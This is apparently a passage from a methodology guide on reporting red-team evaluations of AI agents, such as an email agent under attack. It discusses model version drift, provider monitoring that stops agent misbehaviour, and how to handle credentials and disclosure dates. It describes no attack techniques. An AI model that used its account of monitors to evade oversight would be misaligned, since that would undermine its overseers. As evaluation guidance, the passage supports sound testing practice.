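A fixed identifier still doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. Anthropic says that the safety classifiers, the software that routes requests, and the sampling logic can change while the model stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made them worse at understanding images. It advised customers to rerun evaluations that used images, which could include tests of agents that read screenshots. The report therefore needs the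 test dates as well as the identifier. The evaluator could also run the same few attacks at the start and end of testing to detect a change.

Reports often don't say which safeguards were on, and sometimes the evaluator may not know. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring that checks some agents' work for signs of misbehaviour and can stop a conversation. Suppose the email agent ran on that model and the monitoring stopped 30 of 100 attacks. An evaluator who counted these only as failed attacks would credit the model for what the monitoring did. The report should say which safeguards the provider applies by default and give a separate count of the runs they stopped.

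Another failure is to publish a system prompt that still contains a password or access key. Deleting the page isn't enough, because someone may have copied it, so the owner has to cancel the credential immediately. TAIRC would allow credentials in the restricted record but not in the public report. Leaving them out of both, and noting only that the prompt contained one, would be safer. The evaluator should remove the credential before computing the hash. Removing it later would change the hash, so the evaluator couldn't reveal the hashed file without exposing the credential.

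The phrase "withheld for security" is too vague without a release date and a list of who already has access. The evaluator of the email agent could instead write: "We have withheld the system prompt until the vendor releases a fix or until 15 March 2027, whichever comes first. The vendor, the model's developer and our auditor have it now."

The rule that sets the date has to be unambiguous too. Garrity found that Anthropic promised in one part of its disclosure policy to release details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but wrote in another part that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. If a patch came out on day 20, a reader could expect the details on day 20 or day 65.
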